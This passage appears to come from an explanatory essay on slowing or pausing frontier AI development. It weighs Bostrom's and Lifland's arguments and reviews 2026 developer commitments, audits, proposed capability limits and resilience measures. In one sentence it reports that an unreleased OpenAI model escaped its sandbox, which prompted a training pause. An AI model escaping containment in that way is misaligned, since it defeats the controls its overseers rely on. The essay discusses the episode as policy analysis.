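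The leap after a pause could be large. If governments stopped big training runs for two years while methods kept improving threefold a year, the first run afterward would be nine times as effective as the last one before, even on the same chips. The leap would be smaller if methods improved more slowly without large experiments, as they might. A pause that also covered research on methods would reduce it further, but inspectors would find that research much harder to detect than a data center.

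A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrived, another short delay would seem reasonable. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest if a single authority controls the decision.

Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But leads are only a few months, so such a pause can't last long. A national moratorium could last longer but might move the work to the military. A strict international ban could last longest, but it also has the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He also describes a more limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that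 their biggest AI centers are idle.

The case for a longer pause depends on how much time safety research needs. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

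In the essay Lifland is answering, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nobody yet knows whether the extra safety work needed is closer to one year or ten. A leading country could do one year of it before its rivals catch up, but if ten are needed, no country's lead is long enough and Lifland's conclusion follows.

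Lifland's plan allows for other countries continuing AI development. Its weakness is that the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything. That sacrifice could persuade China that restraint was safe if the two countries were in a stag hunt, but it would be wasted in a prisoner's dilemma without inspection.

### Proposals and commitments in 2026

Several developers slowed their own work in 2026 or proposed that everyone should. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026),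 which noted that agreement could be difficult.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point safety plan with President Trump that centers on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the plan as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

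The accord does not slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same time. No Chinese company signed the accord. If the companies later agreed to slow down, the accord would help mainly because auditors who already worked with them could check whether they were keeping to the agreement.

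**Employees' fears.** On November 24, Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at the two companies, where many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. The number of sources doesn't show how common these opinions are. Still, these employees know the systems well, and many would presumably profit from a release, so their doubts deserve more weight than an outsider's. Not releasing the models wouldn't necessarily delay advanced AI, since the companies could still use them internally to build the next ones.

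On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but it is short compared with the delays in Binder's model. At the rate of safety progress in the main example, six weeks would lower a 10 percent launch risk by about a tenth of a percentage point.

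Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A fixed wait would slow development most when AI was improving itself fastest. If each generation took six months to build, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8 percent and a 90-day wait by half. If AI cut the work to one month, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by almost half and 90 days would make it four times as long.

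The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants written into law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the others as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and a general policy of pacing development.

**OpenAI's proposed limits.** On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance,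 or a penalty for breaking the rules. Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost".

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better prediction. A company would promise not to go below a certain score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

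Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but named three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could easily manipulate it. And a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models through more reinforcement learning, so the limit would push development in that direction.

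Kaplan's objections are a reason to combine several measures, and Pachocki had already proposed using perplexity alongside others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three more: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among uses.

Outsiders would still have to check the figures. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But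 a rival deciding whether to hold back would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the redacted evidence.

In terms of the two-developer example, these announcements should lower each company's estimate of the chance that its rivals will race regardless. The companies have also shown that they will accept delays of several weeks. None has yet accepted a delay so long that it lost its place among the leaders, so 2026 offers little evidence about whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

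### Widening the window

People who fear losing the chance to develop AI can try to preserve it, for example by making recovery from a collapse more likely. In Binder's model, with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of collapse and the best launch date, the chance that everything goes well is 93.6 percent if every collapse is permanent and 96.3 percent if only one in ten is. This gain of 2.7 percentage points is less than the 3.6 points people would gain, if every collapse were permanent, by waiting for the best date instead of launching at once. The gain from improving recovery would be smaller if most collapses were already temporary, as the research on recovery suggests.

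Clean energy helps most because it slows climate damage, reduces dependence on imported fuel and leaves coal for later generations. Cheap clean energy keeps coal in the ground at a lower cost than buying mines to close them. Dams and simple wind turbines would be more useful to survivors of a collapse than solar panels, which they could not easily replace. Governments could also favor leaving shallow coal deposits unmined, especially near farmland and ports, because people with simple tools could not reach deeper ones.

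Storing knowledge is probably the cheapest measure. Printed manuals could cover the simple early steps that most library books leave out, and copies could be kept in several languages and several dry places. Their editors would have to decide what to include about AI. Including instructions for building it but leaving out the research on its dangers could make a second attempt riskier than the first.

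Resilience means making a collapse less likely. Grain reserves and farming spread over many regions would help most against the risk of food shortages leading to war. Spare transformers would help countries restore electricity after an attack or a solar storm. A second center of advanced chip-making would protect against a war over Taiwan, but it would also spread the ability to build AI and make a joint slowdown harder to enforce.

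A government can fill grain stores within a few years, but replacing most fossil fuels takes decades. If advanced AI arrives by 2040, much of the work on energy will come too late to affect the window. That work would still reduce climate damage, and grain and spare equipment could help people through a disaster that AI caused.

### Measures that help either way

| Measure | If the date is fixed | If a joint delay is possible |
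|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Lowers the launch risk | Shortens the delay that people need |
| Protecting AI models from theft | Preserves a careful developer's lead | Stops outsiders from continuing with a stolen model |
| Outside evaluators in AI companies | Give early warning of dangerous systems | Check that companies keep their promises |
| Records of where large groups of chips are | Help governments respond to accidents and misuse | Make cheating easier to detect |
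| Better cyber defenses and vaccine supplies | Limit the harm from misuse | Make a longer wait safer |
| Food reserves and spare grid equipment | Help people survive a disaster caused by AI | Reduce the chance of collapse during the wait |

Even these measures can backfire. A reckless government might launch sooner because it has a safety technique, and evaluators might reassure the public about a system they had misjudged. But none of these measures requires knowing whether the date is fixed.

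Paying a favored company to build AI faster helps only if a delay is impossible, and otherwise could prevent one. A long moratorium in one country would work only if other countries followed. If American and Chinese companies instead stopped their largest training runs together for two weeks and let inspectors confirm it, they would lose very little time, and both governments would learn whether a longer agreement could work.
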